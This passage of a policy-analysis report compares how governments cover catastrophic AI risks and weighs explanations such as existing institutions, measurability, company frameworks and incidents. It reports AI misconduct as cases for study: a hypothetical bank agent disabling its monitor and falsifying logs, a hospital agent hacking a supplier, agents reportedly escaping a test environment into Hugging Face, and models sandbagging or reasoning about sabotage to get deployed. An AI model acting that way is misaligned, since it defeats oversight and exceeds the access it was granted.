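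The published evaluations changed too. In November and December 2024 the American and British institutes released joint tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, the last of which also bears on loss of control. By contrast, the headline security results of the American institute's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek were about people misusing or hijacking a model.

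By March 2026 commercial and strategic aims dominated the institute's priorities. NIST (2026), the standards agency to which it belongs, listed five:

- spreading AI through the American economy;
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

Protection from adversaries could include preventing the theft of model weights. None of the other four is specifically about a catastrophic risk, though secure deployment could involve some of the same tests.

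The institute still gained access to more models. In 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives.

But the institute was losing its leaders. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). By November the institute had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report carried by ABC News. Two former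 officials told the AP that the White House had asked the institute to report to it informally. Critics feared this would let politicians alter or suppress findings, while others thought it could bring the institute more influence and money.

The institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That is very little for testing several developers' models. If the institute doesn't test for a risk such as loss of control, it is therefore hard to tell whether officials don't care about that risk or the institute can only afford to test for a few dangers.

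Observers disagreed from the start about what the first renaming meant. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented it as a continuation of the institute's core mission with bipartisan support. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risks and public accountability to speed and competition. The evidence since then favours Carvao on priorities, but MacKenzie was right that model testing would survive. The word "security" has also remained acceptable in Washington. Trump named his June 2026 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and a draft bill that month from the House Science Committee (2026) would have established a "Center for AI Security and Innovation".

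### Canada keeps the word

In 2025, as Canada prepared to host the G7 summit, its government planned to give priority to AI's economic potential, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. But it kept the Canadian AI Safety Institute and its name. The institute is abbreviated CAISI, as was the American centre under its former name. The institute's official description, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, covers fraud and impersonation as well as systems that may "hinder human oversight".

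The institute has also received more money. Canada's 2026 AI strategy set aside C$50 million to expand it, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reported that on 3 December the government announced another $2 million for research on cybersecurity, including the security of AI agents. An institute named for safety can evidently do much the same work as one named for security.

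Canada and Britain agreed a partnership on the "science of AI safety" in 2024. They renewed it in October 2026 as a partnership on "AI security", in an announcement that The St Kitts Nevis Observer carried under the title *Great Britain*. The renewed partnership adds security standards and more sharing of sensitive information. The two countries also promised regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and emerging risks, which could include loss of control.

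### The partial return of safety in 2026

By late 2026 officials were talking about control again, mainly because of the incidents that summer. In Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, described agents that escape their test environments as "misaligned" and proposed an international board to evaluate models before release. Prime Minister Mark Carney signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, launched at the United Nations in September. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace of development, and members of Congress proposed several bills on loss of control.

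Trump responded inconsistently. In September he dismissed warnings of extinction and claimed that a conspiracy was behind calls for regulation, but he also signed the White House Accord. He then set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the force has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches. In October the force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, although its announcement alone doesn't create a legal duty.

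The renamed American institute has moved in the same direction. According to NIST, it has issued practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation. The July incidents happened at these stages. The institute can therefore return to questions of control while avoiding the word "safety", though advising on how to handle incidents differs from testing whether a model would evade its developer.

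### Coverage lost and labels lost

The real losses of coverage were in American federal policy. On the coverage scale, biological misuse and cyber offence fell from 3 under Biden's order to 2 in December 2026, while loss of control and weight security fell from 3 to 1. The order had not covered power concentration. Most of the decline came with the order's revocation, not with the institute's renaming five months later. But the renaming probably made it harder to restore coverage of loss of control, because the institute's new list of tasks left that risk out.

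Britain's institute continued to cover loss of control but stopped using the safety label for it. It gave more prominence to biological misuse and cyber offence, and dropped bias. The international network had named none of these risks before it changed its name, so it had no specific coverage to remove.

Outsiders cannot tell how much American testing for each risk continues in private, since a centre may keep testing models for deception after it stops publishing. The total budgets of the British and American institutes also do not show how they divide their money between misuse and loss of control. That split would be much better evidence of their priorities than their names.

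## Existing institutions as an explanation

The institutional inheritance hypothesis is that a state introduces its first test or rule for an AI risk earlier, and reaches a higher coverage level, where it already has an agency, a legal power and experts for the same harm. If this is right, states should cover loss of control, which no agency handled before AI, later and at a lower level than weapons and hacking.

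A weaker version of this explanation is only that once a government decides to act on a risk, it gives the work to existing institutions. That could be true even if something else, such as public alarm, determines which risks the government acts on.

### Why old institutions would matter

Political scientists call it path dependence when early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), a paper on AI infrastructure, takes three parts of the idea from the political scientist Paul Pierson: increasing returns, sequencing and lock-in. All three can apply to regulators. An agency's staff learn from each case, so giving them a related task takes less work than starting elsewhere (increasing returns). A state that set up a data protection authority before chatbots existed may treat chatbots first as a privacy problem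 (sequencing). Once companies have adapted to one regulator, moving the work to another is disruptive (lock-in).

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that AI develops differently across jurisdictions partly because their institutions have different histories. It mentions the EU's long emphasis on market regulation, which is consistent with the AI Act mostly treating AI systems as products.

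Existing institutions have four practical advantages. One is authority over known firms. A financial supervisor already has a list of banks and regular contact with them, whereas someone would first need to define a new AI agency's jurisdiction, as the AI Now Institute points out. Schwab and colleagues found 55 recommendations from bodies with enforcement powers, 15 of them in four documents for financial firms.

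Existing offences also make it easier to legislate. A legislature that bans sexual images of children can extend the ban to AI-generated images with a short amendment, because the police, courts and penalties are already in place. It would have to create a new offence to ban models that copy themselves, and decide who would be liable.

Some agencies have secret knowledge that a company can't get by hiring people or buying it. Others run reporting channels whose forms, addresses and deadlines companies already know.

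### Old bodies with new tasks

Schwab and colleagues recorded the public bodies that AI rules in their twenty jurisdictions named, and found 144.

| Kind of body | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Predates AI governance and later gained a formal AI mandate | 84 | 58% |
| Predates AI governance and affects AI without a formal mandate | 29 | 20% |
| Created for AI | 31 | 22% |

The largest groups among the 144 bodies are ministries (53) and sectoral regulators (33). Overall, 48% of the bodies have enforcement powers, including about 58% of the older bodies but only 13% of the 31 AI-specific ones. The four AI-specific bodies with these powers are the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill.

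These figures support the weaker version of the hypothesis well, but they are poor evidence for the stronger one. Nearly every ministry is older than AI governance, so a count of the bodies that regulate drones or cryptocurrencies might look much the same. The figures also don't sort the bodies by risk, so they can't show whether states do more about risks for which they already had an agency.

The study's 127 prohibitions come closer to a test of that explanation. They are most numerous where legislators could build on criminal law or online-safety regulation, and there are few where no older law covered similar conduct. All of Britain's binding provisions, for example, are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

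Older law also affects whether anyone looks for violations. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 name no way of detecting a breach. Most of these are in criminal statutes or ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or fear of a bad reputation. Conditional bans name a detection method more often because they usually belong to regimes that already have supervisors. Every independent monitor named in a rule is a body with an older purpose, such as a court or police force, and none is an AI institute.

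In Brazil, the National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, adopted rules on the courts' use of AI while the country's general AI bill was still before the legislature. The rules include a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and corrective orders for failures. The council could act quickly because it already had authority over everyone the rules bind.

### A failure that nobody has to report

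Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents. Eight use channels that governments built for financial crime, cyber incidents, breaches of personal or health data, or online safety, but at least ten, including all five EU provisions, create a channel specifically for AI.

A reporting channel borrowed from an existing regime usually keeps its old trigger, the event that makes a report compulsory. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to maintain its payment software. A monitoring program slows the agent down, so the agent switches the program off and edits the activity log to hide what it did. An engineer discovers this three days later. Payments have run normally, and no customer has lost money. The bank's compliance team then checks whether the bank must report the incident.

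| Channel | Typical trigger | Why this failure doesn't qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Breach of personal data | The agent neither lost nor disclosed customer data |
| Service disruption | Serious outage | Payments continued |
| Financial crime | Suspicious transaction | The agent moved no money |
| Cyber incidents | Attack or unauthorised access | The agent used access the bank had given it |

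The cyber channel comes closest to applying, since a strict supervisor might treat the edited log as tampering. Otherwise the bank can keep to itself that its agent disables oversight and hides that it has done so, and if 200 other banks use the same model, none of them will hear about the problem.

Governments can change what triggers a report without building a new reporting channel. Israel's authority on money laundering and terrorist financing told firms to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion. India's computer emergency team made a similar change for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Both changes mainly concern people who use AI for fraud or hacking, and neither would clearly cover the bank's agent. Reporting rules based on existing institutions therefore seem to cover misuse better than loss of control.

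Existing reporting channels can also be better than new ones. Some financial rules require firms to combine their incident records and look for common causes. Schwab and colleagues found no AI rule that does this, and every AI reporting duty in their study requires one organisation to report on what it controls.

### From nuclear weapons to chatbots

The best-documented link between a long-established security agency and model testing is the National Nuclear Security Administration's work with Anthropic, which began in April 2024. The NNSA is the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile.

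Much of what is known about nuclear weapons is secret, so a company's own testers may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct. To get around this, according to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models for dangerous answers in a secure environment. They then drew up a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about building a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic.

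Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. To protect its users' data, the company tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked the labels. The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The test result is weak evidence that the classifier would raise few false alarms in use. The percentages imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and finding no false alarms among 80 is consistent with a true rate of nearly 4%. Because almost all real conversations are harmless, even a much lower rate would produce more false alarms than genuine cases. In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, which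 a second tool identified as harmless. It also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

The NNSA's work with Anthropic is better evidence that existing institutions lead states to address a risk sooner than that they lead to firmer rules. The NNSA was testing models months before October 2024, when President Biden issued a national security memorandum that called on the Energy Department to contribute. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), a senior NNSA official said the agency's expertise made it "uniquely situated" for the work. The collaboration produced a useful test and a filter, but no legal duty. Anthropic took part voluntarily, and other developers could ignore the method it planned to share through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

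The Commerce Department's testing centre, created for AI, also draws on experts from other agencies. In May 2026 CAISI, as the centre was then called, said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often of models whose developers had reduced or removed the safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that specialists from other agencies can join the tests and that they give regular advice through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

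### The NSA's classified benchmark

For cyber offence, the US government already had an even larger agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects classified networks. President Trump's order of June 2026 gave the NSA a central role in the voluntary review of new models. The order requires a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners.

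Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, even though early access is voluntary. The NSA could presumably test a model already on sale, but it would need the developer's help before then. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

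The order also assigned other tasks to existing agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Treasury, the NSA, the national cyber director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 30 days to form the clearinghouse for cybersecurity information. Only bodies that already had staff could hope to meet that deadline.

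The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently not qualify as a covered frontier model. Inheritance would explain this narrow focus, since the NSA's expertise is in signals and computers. But the order came two months after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. Officials may have worried about hacking first and then chosen the NSA, which would support only the weaker version of the hypothesis.

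An existing agency also brings its working habits to a new task. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already do secret work for the Defense Department, act as independent assessors. This seems sensible because it would keep the classified expertise and add a second opinion.

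### Loss of control without an old agency

Loss of control is hard to explain under the stronger version of the hypothesis. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both name it alongside weapons and cyberattacks, although neither jurisdiction had an agency for it before AI. Across the twenty jurisdictions, as many risk-assessment provisions cover loss of control as cover CBRN uplift. This is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, since governments have had laws and experts on CBRN weapons for decades.

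California and New York both rely partly on existing bodies, which a defender of the hypothesis could cite as support. California's incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires, and New York placed its new AI office inside its financial regulator. The emergency office's existence explains why the reports go there, but the office has no special knowledge of deceptive models, and there is no sign that its existence led legislators to include that risk. The EU and Britain created new bodies, the AI Office and the AI Security Institute.

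The hypothesis fits the US federal government better, since it tests models for weapons and cyber risks but addresses loss of control only in soft law. But existing institutions can't fully explain US coverage. President Biden's 2023 order used an old legal power, the Defense Production Act, to cover all three risks, even though no agency specialised in loss of control. Coverage fell when President Trump revoked the order, although the weapons and cyber agencies existed throughout.

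Coverage of loss of control fell further than coverage of weapons and hacking. This may be because agencies with their own staff and purpose keep some work going after a president loses interest in the wider policy. But coverage of model weight security fell as far as coverage of loss of control, despite the government's long experience of counter-espionage, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

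### The missing ban on offensive cyber capability

With cyber offence the difficulty is reversed. Many governments have cyber agencies, but none of the study's 127 prohibitions covers an offensive cyber capability.

Existing laws may have made a new ban seem unnecessary. The International Center for Law & Economics, which is sceptical of technology-specific rules, argues that existing technology-neutral statutes address most AI harms. Hacking statutes already cover intruders who use AI, but a law on sexual images of children may need an amendment if it covers only real photographs. Existing law could therefore lead a country to adopt a new AI rule for such images but not for hacking.

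This reply makes the hypothesis harder to test. If an old institution can explain both the presence and the absence of a rule, no count of rules could disprove the hypothesis. A testable version would predict new rules where AI has opened a gap in an old law that covers similar conduct. By that standard, the hypothesis partly fails for hacking law, which has such a gap when an AI agent breaks into a network without anyone intending it.

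The defence documents that the study left out may also contain limits on cyber capabilities. Some cyber agencies attack foreign networks as well as defend their own, so they may oppose a ban on tools they want to use. In that case, an experienced agency would make coverage less likely. China's proposed export ban on AI that generates malicious code, by contrast, relies on a catalogue that its ministries already maintained.

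### Evidence that could decide the matter

Schwab and colleagues propose inheritance as a hypothesis for further research. They suggest that reliance on older institutions fits two patterns: rules mostly bind organisations that use AI rather than those that build it, and the bodies that test models lack enforcement powers. Their hypothesis is narrower than the one tested here, because they don't claim that inheritance explains why a state covers one catastrophic risk and neglects another.

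When a state first acted would be a better test of the hypothesis than how many rules it has. Researchers could compare states that have nuclear-weapons laboratories, such as the United States, Britain and France, with similar states that don't, such as Germany and Japan, and record when each began testing models for nuclear risk. If the second group started just as early, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. So few states have such laboratories that the comparison could never be conclusive, and some of the tests will be secret.

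Drafting records would help to separate the two versions. Emails and early drafts of the June order might show whether the NSA proposed the cyber benchmark or White House officials decided on it and then looked for an agency. Similar records could show who proposed clauses on loss of control, for which the hypothesis predicts little lobbying from existing agencies. Researchers would also need figures on staff and budgets, because Schwab and colleagues recorded bodies' powers but not their capacity to use them.

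New agencies offer another way to test this explanation, because creating one changes a state's institutions but not the danger. Britain has had an institute with experts on loss of control since 2023, and three years later developers still have no binding duty. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), a British research body, argued that Britain already had many parts of an AI regime, including this institute, but that they needed new powers and a basis in statute. If Parliament grants those powers, it will matter for this explanation whether they first cover the risks the institute already tests for or those that older regulators understand.

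## Other explanations for the pattern

Several regimes cover loss of control even though no state had an agency for it before AI, so existing institutions explain little of that coverage. Regulators may instead cover the risks they can measure, copy the risk lists in companies' safety frameworks, respond to incidents, or prioritise harms that have a human culprit.

### Measurement

If regulators cover what they can measure, the risks with the best tests should have the highest coverage levels. Tests for cyber offence are the most mature. Bengio and colleagues track models on four cyber benchmarks, whose tasks include triggering known flaws in real software and analysing malware. A computer can often mark the result, because an exploit either works or fails. But scores are a poor guide to how well a model would perform in a real attack. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest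 for high-school students but solved none of the problems in a professional contest.

Tests of biological risk mostly measure knowledge. Models match or beat experts on many question sets about laboratory work, but researchers disagree about whether this knowledge would let novices do work they otherwise couldn't or mainly make experts faster. Testers have given chemical weapons less attention, and developers sometimes withhold results that seem too sensitive to publish. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that it was dangerous, though neither had definitive evidence that it was.

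Another problem with tests for misalignment is that the model may recognise them. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model generated reasoning about whether to "purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed". In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Penalising such behaviour in training can teach a model to hide it from monitors. Researchers also do not know how high the probability of a model undermining control must be to justify compulsory precautions.

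A model can also spoil a test of its biological or hacking skills by deliberately doing badly. The tests for misuse are therefore less reliable than they look, which narrows the gap between them and the tests for misalignment. But it is still fairly clear that the tests for cyber offence are the most mature, followed by those for biology and then misalignment.

Coverage levels mostly don't follow that order. The EU and the three American states have binding duties on all three risks, and Britain, China and South Korea score 2 for each. Only the US federal government clearly fits that order, with a lower score for loss of control than for weapons and hacking. Weight security doesn't fit either, because companies can audit computer security with long-established methods, yet most regimes mention the security of weights only in guidance.

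Governments also seem able to act on AI risks before they can measure them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries and finds that most have relatively well-prepared institutions but are weaker at technical evaluation. It relies on public information, so it may miss tests that governments keep secret.

Ease of measurement is a much better explanation for which developers a law covers. Gupta and Reddie argue in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that American officials used training compute as a proxy for danger because they could count it, whereas intent and a model's effects are hard to measure. The proxy misses some dangerous systems. They say Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware.

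### Company templates

A legislature that wants to regulate frontier AI can start from the safety frameworks that most leading developers already publish. If laws copy these frameworks, they will probably cover and omit the same risks.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) grades the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, based on standards from older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are in four equal groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises its decisions. Each company received a score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, with a lower score for saying it "may consider" a step than for firmly committing to it.

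Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any framework for each criterion would have scored 54%, so unrealistic standards don't fully explain the low scores. The researchers read only the frameworks, so the scores don't reflect good unpublished practices or broken promises. The researchers work for SaferAI, a research organisation that had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and G42 came third. The study also used an older version of Anthropic's framework than the one released in February 2026.

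Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, typically from a list of CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The EU's code of practice requires developers to assess exactly these four. Most frameworks leave out at least one of them without explanation. Nine companies scored zero on searching for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and the other three scored 10% or less.

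A company could name a risk without knowing what to do about it. Measures against loss of control were the weakest part of companies' plans for reducing risk, with a median score of 6%. Google DeepMind had no explicit standard for how much misalignment risk it would accept, because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory. SB 53 mainly requires a company to publish and follow its own framework, so a developer with an equally vague plan could satisfy much of the law.

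The similarity between company lists and legal ones is good evidence that they are connected, but it doesn't show who copied whom. For example, xAI's framework defines catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is close to the threshold in SB 53. Companies that signed the EU's code have to cover its four risks, so some of them may have changed their frameworks to fit the law. Biden's order also named weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control seven months before the companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks, although a few had early versions by then.

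Companies and governments may also have listened to the same experts. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, chaired the International AI Safety Report and helped write the safety chapter of the EU's code. If a small group of researchers persuaded both that the same few risks mattered, the lists would match even if no legislator had read a framework.

Another way to test whether legislators take their priorities from AI companies is to compare bills with what the companies ask for in public. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws to stop people using AI to make biological weapons, Semafor reported. They warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions. But most of the federal bills proposed over the next three months were about AI systems escaping control, and only the FRONTIER Act made biological weapons a main concern. The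 statement also came too late to explain the EU's and California's duties on weapons.

### Economic interests

Gupta and Reddie make a broader argument about industry's influence. They think the US government never defined the "weaponisation" of AI that its controls were supposed to prevent, so officials had no fixed standard to defend when priorities changed. The Commerce Department dropped the export rule on model weights because of its burden on industry and its effect on diplomacy. By December 2025 the security policy had become a trade negotiation, and the government allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

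They also argue that compute thresholds give large companies influence over what regulators treat as a risk. Those companies own the data centres and models that regulators need to examine, and they can afford compliance more easily than a small laboratory.

The economic argument can hold even though technology companies have often lobbied against laws on catastrophic risk, including SB 53. Companies have different interests, and Anthropic supported the bill while trade associations opposed it. A company can also welcome a law while trying to make it cheaper to follow.

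The economic argument can explain almost any result, which weakens it. Large developers could benefit from a threshold that burdens smaller rivals, but also from its repeal. For the five catastrophic risks, the argument best explains how demanding the rules are. Lobbying weakened SB 53, but weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control all stayed in its definition of catastrophic risk.

### Incidents

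In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. If incidents drive regulation, then laws and bills that name loss of control should be rare before that month and common afterwards.

| Date | Text that names loss of control or something close to it |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order, since revoked |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice |
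| September 2025 | California's SB 53 |
| By June 2026 | Bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts |
| **July 2026** | **Attack on Hugging Face** |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act introduced in Congress |
| 3 September 2026 | Ban on superintelligence announced by its sponsors |
| 9 September 2026 | Stop Rogue AI Act announced by its sponsors |
| 19 October 2026 | British government's amendment to its cyber bill |

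The attack can't explain the first half of the table, because every binding duty on loss of control that scores a 3 comes from a text that legislators or officials drafted before July 2026.

In Congress, by contrast, four bills appeared in less than seven weeks. WLRN links the growing number of proposals particularly to the attack, and the sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act cited it as an example of what they wanted to prevent. The chief executives' call for slower AI development came on 12 September, too late to have prompted any of the four bills.

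It is less clear whether the attack prompted the two July bills. They appeared at most about three weeks after it, which is very little time to write a bill as elaborate as the FRONTIER Act. The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the attack, which would be strange if the attack had inspired the bill. Both sets of sponsors had probably started work earlier, and the attack may have brought their bills more attention and support.

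Anthropic's draft bill, which also covers loss of control, has a similar history. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that the company told Politico it had based the bill on proposals it had been promoting to legislators since June. If the company's account is right, at least one developer was asking for a law on loss of control before the attack made the subject urgent.

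Incidents explain less well why regimes address or omit the other risks. The EU and the three states wrote duties on biological weapons without waiting for an AI-assisted attack. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in early 2026 has not led any regime to adopt a binding rule that names power concentration. An alarming event seems to speed up legislation when a proposal already exists and the government is willing to consider it.

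### The missing wrongdoer

Most serious crimes require *mens rea* (a guilty mind), which usually means that the accused intended the harm or knew it was likely. This requirement suits misuse, because someone who asks a model for help with a nerve agent and then makes one has plainly done wrong. When a misaligned model causes harm, though, there may be nobody to accuse of intending it or knowing it was likely.

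Suppose a hospital orders medicines through an AI agent that a software company built on another developer's model. When a supplier's website goes down, the agent breaks into the supplier's network to place the order, and its intrusion corrupts the delivery records of 40 other hospitals. The hospital's staff had told the agent only to keep the pharmacy stocked, and neither the software company nor the developer wanted it to hack anyone. A prosecutor would struggle to show that any of them intended the intrusion.

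Civil law has a similar difficulty if victims must prove negligence, because they have to show who was careless and how. Bengio and colleagues describe liability for agents' actions as unsettled, especially when several agents interact and nobody can tell where the failure began.

If this explanation is right, regimes should cover misuse thoroughly and loss of control hardly at all. Ordinary criminal law roughly fits that pattern, but the AI laws of the EU and the three American states don't, because a legislature can write rules that don't require a guilty mind. Under strict liability, a person or company must pay for certain kinds of harm even if they took reasonable care. Many countries apply a version of this rule to manufacturers of defective products. If it applied to the hospital's agent, the other hospitals would need to prove that the agent or its model was defective and caused their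 losses, but not that anyone had been careless.

Product-safety law goes further by applying before any harm occurs. A manufacturer must check that its product is safe, and it breaks the law by failing to check, even if no harm follows. The EU's AI Act uses this approach, which helps explain how it could include loss of control without naming a culprit. In Congress, Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz are revising a 2023 bill whose drafts would reportedly make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms. WLRN's summary doesn't make clear whether a company would be liable without fault.

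Strict liability is a limited answer to catastrophic risk. A developer can't fully compensate the victims of a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and nobody can sue over a near miss. Victims still have to prove which system caused the harm.

Gupta and Reddie offer another way around the problem of intent. They would define weaponisation to include either the deliberate use of AI to cause harm or a system's immediate capability to cause it. A model that could design a new pathogen would count even if its developer had built it for vaccine research and nobody had misused it. But their definition might miss a model that deceives its developer and has no weapons or hacking skills, because that model has a bad tendency rather than a dangerous capability.

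The need for a wrongdoer seems to influence how legislators write about risks, though it doesn't determine which risks they cover. SB 53 lists acts that would be crimes if a human had committed them. The AI Kill Switch Act defines loss of control in terms of what the developer or operator intended. Both describe a machine's behaviour by comparing it with human conduct or wishes.

### Which explanation fits which risk

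The company-template and measurement explanations fit biological and chemical misuse about equally well. They are hard to separate because companies choose risks partly by whether they can measure them. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI and Meta both require a risk to be "measurable" before they include it, and Cohere left out autonomous AI partly because research methods were immature. A law that copied such a list would favour measurable risks even if no legislator had thought about measurement.

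The treatment of biological design tools slightly favours the explanation that legislators used company frameworks as templates. Researchers can assess these tools, and one study cited by Bengio and colleagues judged that 23% of the best-performing ones had high potential for misuse. Most of that group were fully open source. Yet the EU's systemic-risk rules and the state laws leave out specialised tools, which would fit the use of templates from companies that mainly build general-purpose models.

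For **cyber offence**, measurement is the best explanation of what public institutes test. In the United States, we can't separate it from institutional inheritance, because the National Security Agency had responsibility for cyber threats and the expertise to design a test. Legal form better explains why the state laws leave out attacks that a criminal directs. Hacking statutes already punish the criminal, so legislators may have thought only attacks by an unsupervised model needed a new rule. The EU's code covers both kinds of attack, so this can't be a general explanation.

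**Loss of control** is the hardest case for the measurement and legal form explanations, because both predict that regimes will neglect it, yet some address it. The template explanation fits the rules written before July 2026, though companies and governments may have taken the idea from the same researchers. The incident explanation fits the later federal proposals. The two explanations can't be separated for the FRONTIER Act, because the bill borrows its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53 and appeared just after the attack.

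Templates also explain the form of the states' duties on **weight security**. Companies describe in their frameworks how they protect weights, and the states require them to keep doing so. The descriptions vary in detail. Amazon's fills nearly three pages and names its encryption standards, while xAI states only that its security is "appropriate". None of the four explanations accounts for why other regimes have so little on the subject. Because a thief is a human wrongdoer, the explanation based on legal form would predict strong rules, unless governments think existing laws against hacking and theft are enough.

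Power concentration also involves a human wrongdoer, yet no regime has a binding rule that names it. This may be because the risk is hard to measure, because legislators copy company frameworks that omit it, or because governments are reluctant to bind themselves. A company could help distinguish these explanations by adding power concentration to its framework before anyone had a good way to measure it. If legislators then copied the new entry into rules for developers, the influence of company frameworks would be a better explanation than difficulty of measurement. If they applied it to companies but exempted the state, governments' reluctance to bind themselves would explain the exemption.
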